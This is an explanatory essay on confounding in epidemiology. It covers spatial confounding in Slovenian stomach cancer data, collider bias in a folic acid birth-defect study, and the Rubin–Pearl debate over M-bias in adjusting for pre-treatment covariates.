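The best-known example concerns stomach cancer in the 194 municipalities of Slovenia between 1995 and 2001. Municipalities with higher socioeconomic scores had less of it. Brian Reich, James Hodges and Vesna Zadnik analysed the data in 2006, and *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding* (Urdangarin, Goicoa and Ugarte, 2022) reports their estimates. Without the spatial term, β was −0.137 with a variance of 0.0004, so a municipality one unit higher on the score had about 13 percent less stomach cancer. With the spatial term, β was −0.022 with a variance of 0.0016,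 or about 2 percent less. The first estimate is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, and the second is about half a standard deviation from zero.

Hodges and Reich (2010) returned to the example in *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love*. According to *Alleviating confounding in spatio-temporal areal models* (2020), they showed that the random effect does not correct β by standing in for missing variables that have a spatial pattern, though analysts had commonly supposed that it did. Hodges and Reich also showed, as Urdangarin and colleagues report, that the random effect can change β even when the missing variables are unrelated to the exposure. So the spatial term, like Z in the odds-ratio example, can change an estimate that had no confounding to remove.

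The coefficient changes because the spatial term and the exposure can explain the same variation in the outcome. Socioeconomic status varies smoothly across Slovenia, and a random effect that favours smooth patterns can reproduce much of it. *Spatial Confounding*, a review of the field by Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), shows that in a linear model the coefficient with the spatial term exactly equals the coefficient without it, minus the slope from a regression of the estimated spatial effects on the exposure. The coefficient stays the same only if the estimated spatial effects are uncorrelated with the exposure.

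The size of the change in the Slovenian coefficient is less certain than the 2006 figures suggest. When Pim and colleagues refitted the data, the spatial term weakened the association only moderately. Such models need prior assumptions about how strongly to smooth, and different assumptions might explain the discrepancy.

The origin of the term is also disputed. In a 1993 study of lung cancer in Sardinia, David Clayton and colleagues wrote of "confounding by location" and remarked that location may act as a confounder where the exposure and the disease have similar spatial patterns. Reich, Hodges and Zadnik introduced "spatial confounding" in 2006 for the correlation between the exposure and the random effect. Connor Donegan objects that later writers attribute their own criticism of spatial models to the 1993 paper. The objection has some force, since Clayton's remark can just as well be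 read as a reason to take location into account. Confounding in the 2006 sense is a property of the fitted model, so removing the random effect ξ removes it, regardless of what causes stomach cancer.

### Restricted spatial regression

Reich, Hodges and Zadnik reasoned that the random effect ξ belongs in the model only to get the uncertainty right, and should not alter β. Their method, *restricted spatial regression*, prevents the shift in β by splitting ξ into a part that the exposure can reproduce and a part uncorrelated with the exposure, and deleting the first part. The model then attributes to the exposure all the variation that either it or ξ could explain, and the Slovenian coefficient returns to roughly its non-spatial value.

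Under the definition in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods* (Khan and Calder, 2019), a method of this kind "alleviates spatial confounding" if it gives the same coefficient as the non-spatial model, with a variance between those of the non-spatial and spatial models. This definition takes the non-spatial estimate as correct and makes no reference to the true effect of the exposure.

Khan and Calder then proved, for normally distributed outcomes, that the methods achieve the first aim but often miss the second, because the variance is frequently smaller than in the non-spatial model when it was meant to be larger. The resulting intervals are too narrow and too often exclude zero when the true coefficient is zero. In simulations, this happened even when the unexplained spatial variation was unrelated to the exposure, as the methods assume. Khan and Calder concluded that an analyst interested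 in the coefficient would do better to leave out the spatial term, and their simulations with counts supported this conclusion.

Most of the field has accepted the criticism. Pim and colleagues report one dissent, from Bradley (2024), who regards the restricted model as a rewriting of the ordinary spatial model that is sound as long as nobody mistakes its coefficient for the original one. They also report Zimmerman and Ver Hoef's finding that the restriction leaves predictions for new locations unchanged, so it harms only inference about β.

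### An unmeasured common cause that varies across the map

Spatial statisticians had used the word for more than a decade before anyone gave it a strictly causal meaning. In the version that Pim and colleagues now adopt, the data come from

Y(s) = β₀ + βX(s) + Z(s) + ε(s)

where s is a location and Z is an unmeasured variable with a spatial pattern. Spatial confounding is the bias in β that arises when Z is a common cause of exposure and outcome and the analyst leaves it out. This is the structural sense of the word, with a map attached. Greenland and colleagues had already written a close relative of the model in 1999, with a random deviation for each population in place of Z, and had identified the confounding with the correlation between those deviations and the exposures.

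Under this meaning, the Slovenian shift could be a correction. Suppose, for illustration, that remote municipalities were poorer and that their residents ate more preserved food, which raised their risk. Remoteness would then be a common cause, −0.137 would be a biased estimate of the effect of socioeconomic status, and a move towards −0.022 could reduce that bias. Urdangarin and colleagues attribute this view to Gilbert and co-workers (2022), who hold that collinearity between exposure and random effect should not be a problem in itself, because anyone who suspects unmeasured covariates should expect the estimate to change.

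On this account, restricted spatial regression has a more serious problem than narrow intervals. Making the spatial term uncorrelated with the exposure amounts to assuming that no missing variable is correlated with the exposure. Confounders are correlated with the exposure by definition, so the method assumes that there is no confounding in the causal sense. If there is some, the method returns the biased non-spatial estimate. It was considered a cure for confounding in the 2006 sense, but it leaves the bias from confounding in the later, causal sense.

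The non-spatial coefficient measures how much less stomach cancer the better-off municipalities had. A health ministry may want that figure when deciding where to put its clinics, but it needs the causal effect to know whether raising incomes would prevent cancer.

To estimate the causal effect without measuring Z, the analyst can use location as a proxy. Gilbert and colleagues showed in 2021 that this requires location to determine Z completely, so that holding location fixed also holds Z fixed and blocks the back-door path through Z. The exposure must still vary when location is fixed, because otherwise there are no different exposure levels to compare.

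The Slovenian data have one exposure value per municipality, so a separate, unrestricted correction for each municipality would fit the counts perfectly and leave no information about β. The analyst has to assume that Z changes more gradually over space than socioeconomic status does, so that neighbouring municipalities have nearly the same Z but differ in status. The data cannot confirm this assumption because Z is unmeasured.

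### When a spatial term reduces the bias

Paciorek (2010), in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias*, had similarly found through analysis and simulation that a spatial model reduces bias only if some of the variation in the exposure is on a smaller scale than the unmeasured confounding. In an application to black carbon pollution and birth weight, controlling for large-scale variation appeared to reduce the bias but made the estimated effect of pollution less certain.

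Dupont, Marques and Kneib later derived the bias for a linear model, in a result that Pim and colleagues reproduce. In simplified form, it breaks the map into patterns, from broad gradients to fine patchwork:

bias = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢzᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ²

Here xᵢ and zᵢ are the amounts of pattern i in the exposure and the confounder. The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It is small for broad patterns, which the random effect absorbs easily, and large for fine patterns, which the smoothing penalty mostly keeps out of the random effect. In a model without a spatial term, every weight is 1.

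Suppose an exposure contains equal amounts of one broad and one fine spatial pattern (x = 1 for both), and adding a spatial term to the regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Without the term, the bias is 0.5 whether the confounder contains only the broad pattern or only the fine one (z = 1 for the pattern it contains). With the term, the bias is 0.1 if the confounder is broad and 0.9 if it is fine. The estimate moves by 0.4 in both cases, towards the truth in the first and away from it in the second, so the size of the change can't be used to tell whether the estimate improved.

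Confidence in spatial models therefore depends on beliefs about the spatial scale of the missing variables. *Spatial Confounding in Multivariate Areal Data Analysis* (2025) defends the ordinary spatial model with simulations in which it did better than a non-spatial one despite spatial confounding and a wrongly specified spatial structure. This gives some support for using the model when the confounders resemble the simulated ones. Pim and colleagues cite proofs that, with enough data, a common spatial estimator converges on the true coefficient if the exposure contains some non-spatial variation, and that no method can do so if the exposure is much smoother than the confounder.

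A newer method, Spatial+, applies the scale condition directly. It fits a smooth surface to the exposure, subtracts it, and uses the residuals alongside a spatial term for the outcome. In simulations by Urdangarin and colleagues, it seemed to come closest to the true coefficient, though sometimes with inflated standard errors. When Pim and colleagues applied it to Slovenia, the coefficient for socioeconomic status shrank almost to zero. Nearly all the association between socioeconomic status and cancer lay in the broad spatial patterns that the method removes. Because so little local variation remained, the result is weak evidence that socioeconomic status has no effect.

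Lung cancer in the counties of Pennsylvania provides a check because smoking is known to cause it. The non-spatial model shows a strong association between lung cancer and smoking prevalence. Adding the spatial term weakens the association, and the interval may then include zero, though nobody would conclude that smoking is harmless. Pim and colleagues call this the "classic signature of spatial confounding" and credit restricted regression and Spatial+ with recovering the association. Here they use the term in its 2006 sense, but elsewhere their review defines spatial confounding as bias from an omitted common cause and explains that restricted regression does not remove that bias.

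## Folic acid and birth defects: statistical rules that pick the wrong estimate

Statistical rules for choosing adjustment variables can all agree and still be wrong, in real data as well as in constructed tables. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues (2002), in *Causal Knowledge as a Prerequisite for Confounding Evaluation*, give an example from research on neural tube defects. These malformations, such as spina bifida, arise when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close early in pregnancy. Folic acid, a B vitamin, prevents some of them.

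### A crude and an adjusted odds ratio

The data come from a case-control study, in which investigators start from the outcome and look back at the exposure. The investigators interviewed mothers of malformed children born around Boston, Philadelphia and Toronto between 1992 and 1997. The cases were 237 mothers of infants with neural tube defects, and the controls were 943 mothers of infants with other birth defects that researchers think are unrelated to folic acid. The investigators chose these controls because a mother whose child has a defect may recall her pregnancy more thoroughly than the mother of a healthy child. The exposure was taking folic acid every day in the first two months after the last menstrual period.

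Among the cases, 43 mothers (18 percent) had taken folic acid, compared with 239 (25 percent) among the controls. The crude odds ratio is (43 × 704)/(194 × 239) = 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.94. A case-control study can't measure risks directly, because the investigators decide how many cases to include. But for a rare outcome the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so folic acid appears to lower the risk by about a third.

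The investigators also recorded C, a yes-or-no variable. Hernán and colleagues do not say at first what C is, only that it does not lie on the causal pathway from folic acid to the defects.

| | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C present, folic acid | 19 | 8 | 1.09 |
| C present, no folic acid | 100 | 46 | |
| C absent, folic acid | 24 | 231 | 0.73 |
| C absent, no folic acid | 94 | 658 | |
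| Everyone, folic acid | 43 | 239 | 0.65 |
| Everyone, no folic acid | 194 | 704 | |

The odds ratios in the two strata did not clearly differ (p = 0.43), so Hernán and colleagues combined them into one adjusted odds ratio of 0.80, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.20. This interval includes 1, the value for no association, but the crude interval does not, so the choice of analysis affects what a reader would conclude.

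### Three rules that recommend adjustment

Stepwise selection adds a variable to a regression model when its p-value falls below a cut-off. Hernán and colleagues kept folic acid in the model and set the cut-off at 0.10. The p-value for C was below 0.001, so the procedure selects it.

Going from 0.65 to 0.80 is a change of 23 percent, so the 10 percent change rule also favours the adjusted estimate.

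The three-part criterion gives the same answer. C is associated with the exposure, since its odds among controls who took folic acid were half those among controls who did not (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.23 to 1.07). It is strongly associated with the outcome among the unexposed (odds ratio 15.22, interval 10.09 to 22.95), and it is not on the causal pathway. The interval for the first association includes 1, but the criterion requires only an association, not statistical significance.

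### What C was

C records whether the pregnancy ended in stillbirth or therapeutic abortion, both called "loss" below. A loss cannot cause a neural tube defect, because the tube closes or fails to close long before. But the defect often leads to a loss. *Prevention of neural tube defects* (Wald and Sneddon, 1991) reports a trial in which 23 of 27 women with an affected pregnancy had it terminated. In the case-control data, half of the case pregnancies and 6 percent of the control pregnancies ended in loss.

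It is less certain how folic acid is connected to loss. Hernán and colleagues draw four possible causal diagrams, in which U is an unmeasured variable. Each diagram also has an arrow from folic acid to the defect.

- folic acid → loss ← defect
- folic acid ← U → loss ← defect
- folic acid → loss ← U → defect
- folic acid ← U₁ → loss ← U₂ → defect

Folic acid and the defect share no common cause in any of these diagrams, so their crude association is due entirely to the effect of folic acid. Loss is a collider in all four, so holding it fixed opens a blocked path.

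Hernán and colleagues also draw four diagrams in which C is a variable such as maternal age, maternal obesity or a family history of birth defects, and adjusting for it is right or at least helpful. All eight diagrams imply the associations that the three rules check for, so the rules cannot distinguish the helpful adjustments from the harmful ones. Someone who knows that C is a loss can reject three of the four helpful diagrams, because they require C to come before the supplements or the defect. In the fourth, C is a marker for an unmeasured common cause, such as a gene variant that lowers folate and raises the risk of the defect. Timing does not exclude this diagram, but Hernán and colleagues expect most investigators to find the harmful ones more likely.

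C would have failed a stricter checklist, because some textbooks require that a confounder not be affected by the exposure or the outcome, and the defect can cause a loss. But applying this rule requires knowing what C is. And C would pass in the last of the four harmful diagrams, where it is a collider that neither folic acid nor the defect affects and that could even precede the exposure.

### Dieting and cancer

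Hernán and colleagues use an invented study to illustrate the effect of holding a collider fixed. In it, dieting does not cause cancer, but dieting and cancer each cause weight loss. Half of the dieters and half of the non-dieters have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost weight, dieting | 55 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Lost weight, not dieting | 70 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Weight stable, dieting | 45 | 75 | 0.38 |
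| Weight stable, not dieting | 130 | 190 | 0.41 |
| Everyone, dieting | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Everyone, not dieting | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |

Of people who neither diet nor have cancer, 5 percent lost weight. Dieting raises that share by 20 percentage points and cancer raises it by 30. Among people who lost weight, cancer is therefore less common in dieters, just as, among people who coughed, it was less common in those with an allergy.

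The association also appears among people whose weight was stable, so averaging over the strata does not remove it. The adjustment formula gives a cancer risk of 0.46 with dieting and 0.53 without, which makes dieting look protective. Weight loss would also meet the criteria that C met. It is associated with dieting and with cancer, is not on a pathway from one to the other, and adjusting for it changes the risk ratio by 14 percent, from 1 to 0.86.

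### How adjustment moved the folic acid estimate

The same mechanism can be traced in the birth defect data. The odds ratio among pregnancies that ended in loss equals the crude odds ratio multiplied by a factor built from the share of pregnancies lost in each of the four groups:

0.653 × (0.442 × 0.0653)/(0.0335 × 0.515) = 1.09

The numerator contains the shares for cases who took folic acid and controls who did not, and the denominator contains the shares for controls who took it and cases who did not. The corresponding factor for pregnancies that did not end in loss is 1.11, which gives 0.73.

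If loss depended only on the defect, the shares would cancel, both factors would be 1, and adjusting for C would leave the odds ratio unchanged. Adjusting changes the estimate because folic acid and loss are associated even among women with the same outcome. Hernán and colleagues suggest that folic acid prevents some losses by preventing other birth defects. A woman who took folic acid and lost her pregnancy is then less likely to have lost it because of another defect, so a neural tube defect becomes a more likely explanation. This raises the adjusted odds ratio and makes folic acid look less protective than it is.

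The evidence for this association is weak because only eight controls both took folic acid and lost the pregnancy. *Reducing stillbirths*, a review, cites pooled trials in which folic acid was associated with a 22 percent lower stillbirth rate, but the risk ratio's interval runs from 0.34 to 1.78. So some of the change from 0.65 to 0.80 may be due to chance. That would not be a reason to adjust for C, because C would still not be a common cause.

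The shift is also unlikely to come from the mathematical property that lets odds ratios change after adjustment even without confounding. That effect is small when the outcome is rare, and it usually moves the estimate away from 1 rather than towards it.

Many studies in effect adjust for pregnancy loss without intending to. Investigators often enrol only live births, because stillbirths are hard to identify, as are the drugs and vitamins the mothers took. In these data, that restriction would have given an odds ratio of 0.73. Investigators also commonly adjust for birth weight, length of gestation or the mother's weight gain, all of which the exposure or the defect may affect. Even the crude estimate of 0.65 has some of the same problem, because the study could not include miscarriages in which nobody could tell whether the fetus had a defect.

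Hernán and colleagues call the bias from holding a common effect fixed *selection bias*, and reserve "confounding" for the bias from an uncontrolled common cause. Both make the exposed and unexposed groups incomparable, so writers who equate confounding with incomparability call both "confounding". The two need different handling, because an analyst removes confounding by adjusting for the common cause but avoids this kind of selection bias by not adjusting for the common effect.

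An investigator may deliberately adjust for a consequence of the exposure to isolate the exposure's other effects on the outcome. This can introduce bias for the same reason. Antiepileptic drugs lower folate and may also cause birth defects in other ways, so an investigator might compare women with the same folate level to estimate the drugs' direct effect. But alcohol also lowers folate and may be associated with birth defects. Among women with equally low folate, those who do not take the drugs are more likely to be drinkers. If the investigator has no data on alcohol, the estimate will be biased.

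### What the trials support

Randomised trials of folic acid provide evidence that does not depend on choosing adjustment variables. Wald and Sneddon's trial enrolled 1,817 women who had already had an affected pregnancy, and randomly assigned them to folic acid, other vitamins, both or neither. Of the 1,195 women whose pregnancy outcome could be classified, 27 had a fetus or infant with a neural tube defect, 6 in the folic acid groups and 21 in the others. The risk ratio was 0.28, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.71. The investigators stopped the trial early because of this result. Stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect, but correcting for it only raised the risk ratio to 0.33. The investigators included terminated pregnancies in their count, and live births alone would have accounted for only four of the cases.

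A later trial enrolled women who were mostly planning a first pregnancy. *Prevention of the first occurrence of neural-tube defects by periconceptional vitamin supplementation* (1992) reports no cases of neural-tube defects among 2,104 women who took a multivitamin with 0.8 mg of folic acid, and six among 2,052 who took only trace elements and a little vitamin C.

The trials show that folic acid prevents neural tube defects, so it would be a mistake to read the adjusted interval of 0.53 to 1.20 as a sign that it does not work. The trials are much less useful for choosing between the estimates of 0.65 and 0.80, because Wald and Sneddon's participants had about ten times the usual risk and took 4 mg a day. Hernán and colleagues cite the trial as evidence for 0.4 mg, a tenth of that dose. The evidence for the lower dose is mostly observational. *Effects of preconception care and periconception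 interventions on maternal nutritional status* pools two non-randomised studies, one with 0.4 mg a day and the other with 5 mg. The combined risk ratio is 0.53, and the effect was statistically significant only for 0.4 mg, but the review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

Newer observational results vary. In *Folic Acid Supplementation to Prevent Neural Tube Defects*, Viswanathan, Urrutia and colleagues (2023) report a Norwegian cohort in which women who took folic acid before and during pregnancy had about half the risk of neural tube defects in 2006–2013, but no significant benefit in 1999–2005. Such estimates may overstate the effect, because women who take supplements may be healthier in other ways. Wald and Sneddon suspected this of an earlier non-randomised study, which found a sevenfold difference in risk, compared with a threefold difference in their own trial.

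The same concern applies to the crude estimate of 0.65, because women who plan their pregnancies are more likely to take folic acid and may take better care of themselves generally. Hernán and colleagues assumed for the sake of the example that there were no such common causes. When they adjusted for region, maternal age, education and whether the pregnancy was planned, the odds ratio was 0.72, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.05. This is about midway between 0.65 and 0.80, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone that the crude estimate is closer to the truth than the one adjusted for C. The reasons for leaving C out come from the order of events and the biology. If several diagrams seem equally plausible, Hernán and colleagues recommend running an analysis for each and stating its assumptions.

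### How investigators choose variables

Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, in *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies*, examined 623 studies published in 2003, 2013 and 2023 in ten high-impact medical and epidemiological journals. They classified each study by how it reported choosing its adjustment variables.

| Reported method | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variables listed without justification | 281 | 45.1% |
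| Established association with the outcome | 139 | 22.3% |
| Statistical criteria | 121 | 19.4% |
| Causal model, drawn or explained | 42 | 6.7% |
| No adjustment | 22 | 3.5% |
| Adjustment for unspecified variables | 18 | 2.9% |

Stepwise selection and the change-in-estimate rule both selected pregnancy loss (C). An investigator who relied only on association with the outcome could also have chosen it, because it is strongly associated with neural tube defects. The use of causal models rose from none of 228 studies in 2003 to 37 of 164 in 2023, but the share of studies that gave no justification fell only from 49 to 41 percent.

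*Recent Methodological Trends in Epidemiology* (2024) gives a more favourable picture of four major epidemiological journals in 2019. Most articles chose their variables in advance from subject knowledge, and fewer used the data to select them than in earlier reviews covering 2008 and 2015. The two surveys cover different journals and years, and they may also differ in how they classify a paper that adjusts for age, sex and smoking without giving a reason.

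Medical journals still publish studies that use the data to choose which variables to adjust for. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed studies of risk factors published in 2020 and 2021 in the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* journal families. Of the 58 that aimed to explain an outcome rather than predict it, 13 used stepwise selection. Eleven, six of which also used stepwise selection, first screened variables by testing each one separately against the outcome. Only three of the 58 presented a causal diagram.

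Investigators who draw a causal diagram do not always follow it in their analysis. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, compared 72 published diagrams with the adjustments that the investigators made, and found a mismatch in 39. Of the 67 diagrams that identified confounders, 19 belonged to studies that did not adjust for all of them, mostly because data were missing. In 23 cases the investigators adjusted for extra variables, and in 16 of these the variables were in the diagram but were not confounders. Deng and Du did not measure how much these departures changed the results. Only three of the 72 diagrams showed a collider, and 50 came with no stated evidence for their arrows.

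## The dispute over adjusting for everything measured before treatment

One rule is to adjust for every variable measured before the exposure and for nothing that came later. In the folic acid study, this rule would have kept investigators from adjusting for pregnancy loss, which comes after both the supplements and the defect. The rule also excludes mediators, and it seems to make causal diagrams unnecessary, since investigators usually know what came first even when they can't say what caused what. Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician who works on observational studies, wrote that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment" for a variable that describes people before treatment. Critics replied that adjusting for such a variable can bias an estimate that was correct without it, even when the variable meets every statistical criterion for a confounder.

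### Rubin's defence of the rule

The statistician Donald Rubin, who extended Neyman's potential outcomes from experiments to observational studies, argues by analogy with the randomised trial. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on variables nobody recorded. Without it, an investigator can at least balance the recorded ones. Rubin (2008) holds that investigators should design an observational study to approximate a randomised experiment, without looking at the outcomes. Fixing the comparison in advance prevents them from trying different covariates until the estimate looks right.

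Investigators often balance many covariates at once by using the *propensity score*, a person's probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded covariates. Among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of those covariates.

Rubin set out this approach in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2007, using data from US litigation over tobacco. The next year Ian Shrier wrote to the journal to ask whether propensity scores could increase bias, even in an unlimited sample, if one of the covariates was a certain kind of collider. Rubin replied that the example puzzled him. Shrier, Arvid Sjölander and Pearl then each sent a letter arguing that this could happen, and Rubin answered them in 2009.

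Rubin could not think of a credible case in which he would knowingly accept "substantially different observed distributions of a true covariate" in the two groups (quoted in Guo, Lundborg and Zhao, 2022, *Confounder Selection*). His example was gender, which hardly anyone would leave unbalanced. He also appealed to Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst updates prior beliefs on the evidence. He wrote that the Bayesian paradigm directs analysts to condition on all observed values, and that leaving some out is "nonscientific ad hockery" (quoted in Pearl, 2009, *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*). He thought Shrier's case was too delicate to occur often, and compared it with balancing "a multidimensional cone on its point" (reported in Ding and Miratrix, 2014, *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*).

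### M-bias in a linear example

Three equations are enough to reproduce Shrier's case. Let A be the exposure, Y the outcome and C a covariate measured before A. U₁ and U₂ are unmeasured causes.

A = U₁ + noise

C = U₁ + U₂ + noise

Y = U₂ + noise

U₁, U₂ and the three noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The causal diagram is A ← U₁ → C ← U₂ → Y. Its arrows form an M if the two unmeasured causes are drawn at the top, so writers call the resulting error *M-bias*. A does not appear in the equation for Y, so its effect on Y is zero.

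A regression of Y on A alone gives the right answer, because A and Y are uncorrelated. When the analyst adds C, the coefficient of A becomes

[Cov(A, Y) · Var(C) − Cov(C, Y) · Cov(A, C)] / [Var(A) · Var(C) − Cov(A, C)²] = (0 · 3 − 1 · 1)/(2 · 3 − 1²) = −0.2

As with allergy and cancer among people who cough, U₁ and U₂ are negatively associated among people with the same C. Within such a group, people with a high A tend to have a high U₁, and therefore a low U₂ and a low Y, so A appears to reduce Y. If A raised Y by 0.2 per unit, the adjusted coefficient would be zero and the analyst would miss the effect.

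C meets every criterion in the standard checklist for a confounder. Its correlation with A is 0.41, its correlation with Y among people with the same A is 0.45, and it is not a consequence of A. It also passes the change-in-estimate test. A larger sample makes the biased estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

The example shows where the analogy with randomised trials fails. Before adjustment, people with high and low exposure are comparable in U₂, the unrecorded cause of the outcome. Matching them on C balances C but unbalances U₂, which then falls by 0.2 for each extra unit of the exposure A. Pearl's *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score* (2008) describes such an imbalance as dormant in the crude estimate and awakened by the adjustment. The problem can't arise in an actual trial, because randomisation removes the arrow from U₁ to A.

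The bias also disappears if the analyst measures either U₁ or U₂ and adjusts for both C and that variable. Guo and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether the recorded covariates include everything relevant that precedes the treatment. Rubin's rule is correct if they do, but if some are missing, balancing the rest can increase the bias.

### Conditioning on data and stratifying by a variable

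Rubin's Bayesian argument prompted a discussion on the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician and former student of Rubin. Pearl had pointed out that Bayesians already decline to adjust for mediators when they want a total effect. In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009), Gelman replied that an analyst can estimate the effect separately in each group and then average. He expected the uncertainties in the separate estimates to cancel if the overall effect can be estimated at all. If they did not, he argued, the model must need more prior information.

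In the linear example, the regression coefficient is −0.2 at every level of C, so averaging over C still gives −0.2. This calculation leaves out the prior information that U₁ and U₂ are independent. A Bayesian could include U₁ and U₂ in a model as unknown quantities, along with their independence and the absence of other links. That model would use the data on C, and with enough data its estimate of the effect would still converge to zero. So the Bayesian principle requires an analyst to take account of C, but not to compare people within levels of C. Larry Wasserman, another statistician, made a similar point in the discussion when he said that which formula gives the causal effect depends on the diagram, not on whether one conditions on the data.

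### Seat belts and the missing arrows

Pearl took his main example from Rubin's tobacco study, where the first covariate in the table was seat-belt use. Wearing a seat belt has no effect on smoking or lung disease. It reflects a person's attitudes to social norms, which may affect smoking, and to health and safety, which may affect susceptibility to lung disease. If these attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is the collider in an M-structure. Pearl put club membership and home ownership, also on Rubin's list, in the same category.

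He rejected the comparison with a balanced cone because the bias does not depend on finely tuned numbers. We know without data that two fair coins are independent and stay independent if someone installs a bell that tends to ring when they match.

As Pearl says, M-bias appears whatever the strengths of the arrows, but the diagram must also lack several arrows. U₁ and U₂ must have no common cause, U₁ must not affect Y except through A, U₂ must not affect A, and C must not affect A or Y. We can be sure of such things with coins, but we know much less about attitudes. Ding and Miratrix expect income and family background to shape both of the attitudes in the seat-belt example, and a person's attitude to health probably also affects the decision to smoke.

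They found similar weaknesses in other published examples. In one, the exposure is a type of antidepressant, the outcome is lung cancer, and the collider is coronary artery disease, which depression and smoking both influence. Depression leads to antidepressant use, and smoking leads to lung cancer. But depression very likely makes people smoke more, which creates an ordinary back-door path that doesn't pass through the collider. Pearl concedes that pure M-structures may be rare, but thinks that M-structures embedded in larger diagrams are common, and that adjusting for a variable at the centre of one can increase or decrease the total bias.

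### How large the bias is

For linear models, Ding and Miratrix derived the bias from adjusting for C in a pure M-structure:

bias = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

Here a and b are the correlations of U₁ with A and C, and c and d are the correlations of U₂ with C and Y. In the example above, a and d are 0.71 and b and c are 0.58, which gives a bias of −0.2. Since the numerator is the product of four correlations, the bias shrinks quickly as they weaken. It is −0.067 if all four are 0.5, −0.008 if they are 0.3, and −0.0016 if they are 0.2. A study would need about 1.5 million people to have a 50 percent chance of detecting a bias of −0.0016 at the 5 percent significance level.

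The bias from ordinary confounding by C is a product of only two links, from C to A and from C to Y, so it is usually larger. Ding and Miratrix also examined what they call a butterfly structure, in which C is a real common cause as well as a collider. With all six correlations set to 0.2, the bias was 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Small changes to the linear example have similar consequences. The true effect is zero in every row.

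| Change to the example | Estimate without C | Estimate with C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.20 |
| U₁ and U₂ have correlation 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| U₁ and U₂ have correlation 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| U₁ and U₂ have correlation −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| C raises A and Y by 0.2 per unit | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| C raises A and Y by 0.5 per unit | 0.47 | −0.20 |

In the last two rows both estimates are wrong, and the analyst would need to adjust for C and either U₁ or U₂. But once C's direct effects exceed about 0.2, adjusting for C alone gives a smaller error than not adjusting for it.

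M-bias tends to be small in simulations. Ding and Miratrix cite Liu and co-workers (2012), who simulated large cohort studies in 178 scenarios and found little bias in most of them unless C was very strongly associated with the unmeasured causes. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable except in extreme cases. In support, they report that in butterfly structures with equal correlations, adjusting gave the smaller bias over 75 percent of the possible values. But that is a share of possible values, so we can't use it to judge how often adjusting gives the smaller bias in real studies.

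Pearl objected that strong correlations can produce large biases and that there is no reason to expect positive correlations more than negative ones. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, accept both points. Adjusting does harm when the system is close to deterministic, or when U₁ and U₂ are positively correlated but affect C in opposite directions. The row with a correlation of −0.25 is equivalent to this second case. They had not seen such a pattern in the published examples. In the seat-belt case, the two attitudes are positively correlated and both encourage seat-belt use, which favours adjustment. With correlations of 0.2 in the unfavourable pattern, adjusting increases the bias by less than a fifth.

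### A statistician's doubts about diagrams

Gelman admitted that he found Pearl's notation, including the term "collider", opaque. He would rather control for all the pre-treatment predictors he can and then deal with any remaining problems in the model. His deeper objection is that diagrams are all or nothing, because a missing arrow represents an effect of exactly zero. In the social and environmental problems he works on, "Nothing is zero, everything matters to some extent." If two variables might be linked, he assumes they are and estimates the strength of the link.

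This counts against the exact M-structure, and Ding and Miratrix cite Gelman to make that point. It also counts against adjusting for everything, because if everything affects everything else, no recorded set of covariates is likely to be sufficient. The analyst then has to ask which biased estimate is closer to the truth. As the table shows, the answer depends on the strengths of links to unmeasured variables, and the analyst still needs some causal picture to guess at these. Pearl replied to Gelman that investigators often have such knowledge. For example, anyone who knows that seat belts don't cause smoking or lung disease has a reason to be careful about adjusting for seat-belt use.

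Gelman later came somewhat closer to Pearl's position. In a review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, he agrees that statisticians pay too little attention to where their assumptions come from, and says that both qualitative and quantitative models are necessary. He still doubts that the *do* operator makes sense as a general construct.

### What makes a variable a confounder

If C meets the traditional definition of a confounder and adjusting for it creates bias, the definition needs replacing. In *On the Definition of a Confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) collected candidate definitions from the literature and tested them against two requirements that they think people assume when they use the word. First, adjusting for all the confounders should remove all confounding. Second, for each confounder, there should be some set of other covariates such that adjusting for the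 confounder along with that set removes or reduces bias, compared with adjusting for the set alone.

Two of the five candidate definitions refer to sufficient sets. A sufficient set is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. All five definitions apply only to variables that precede the exposure.

| A variable is a confounder if | Adjusting for all confounders is enough | Every confounder is useful |
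|---|---|---|
| it is associated with the exposure, and with the outcome at a fixed exposure, given some set of other covariates | Yes, assuming faithfulness | No |
| it blocks a back-door path | Yes | No |
| it belongs to every minimally sufficient set | No | Yes |
| it belongs to some minimally sufficient set | Yes | Yes |
| adjusting for it reduces bias, given some set of other covariates | No | Yes, though it may never remove the bias |

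The association-based definition of a confounder fails in the M-structure. C counts as a confounder because it is associated with both A and Y, but adjusting for it never helps. Adding C creates bias unless the analyst has already adjusted for U₁ or U₂, in which case it changes nothing.

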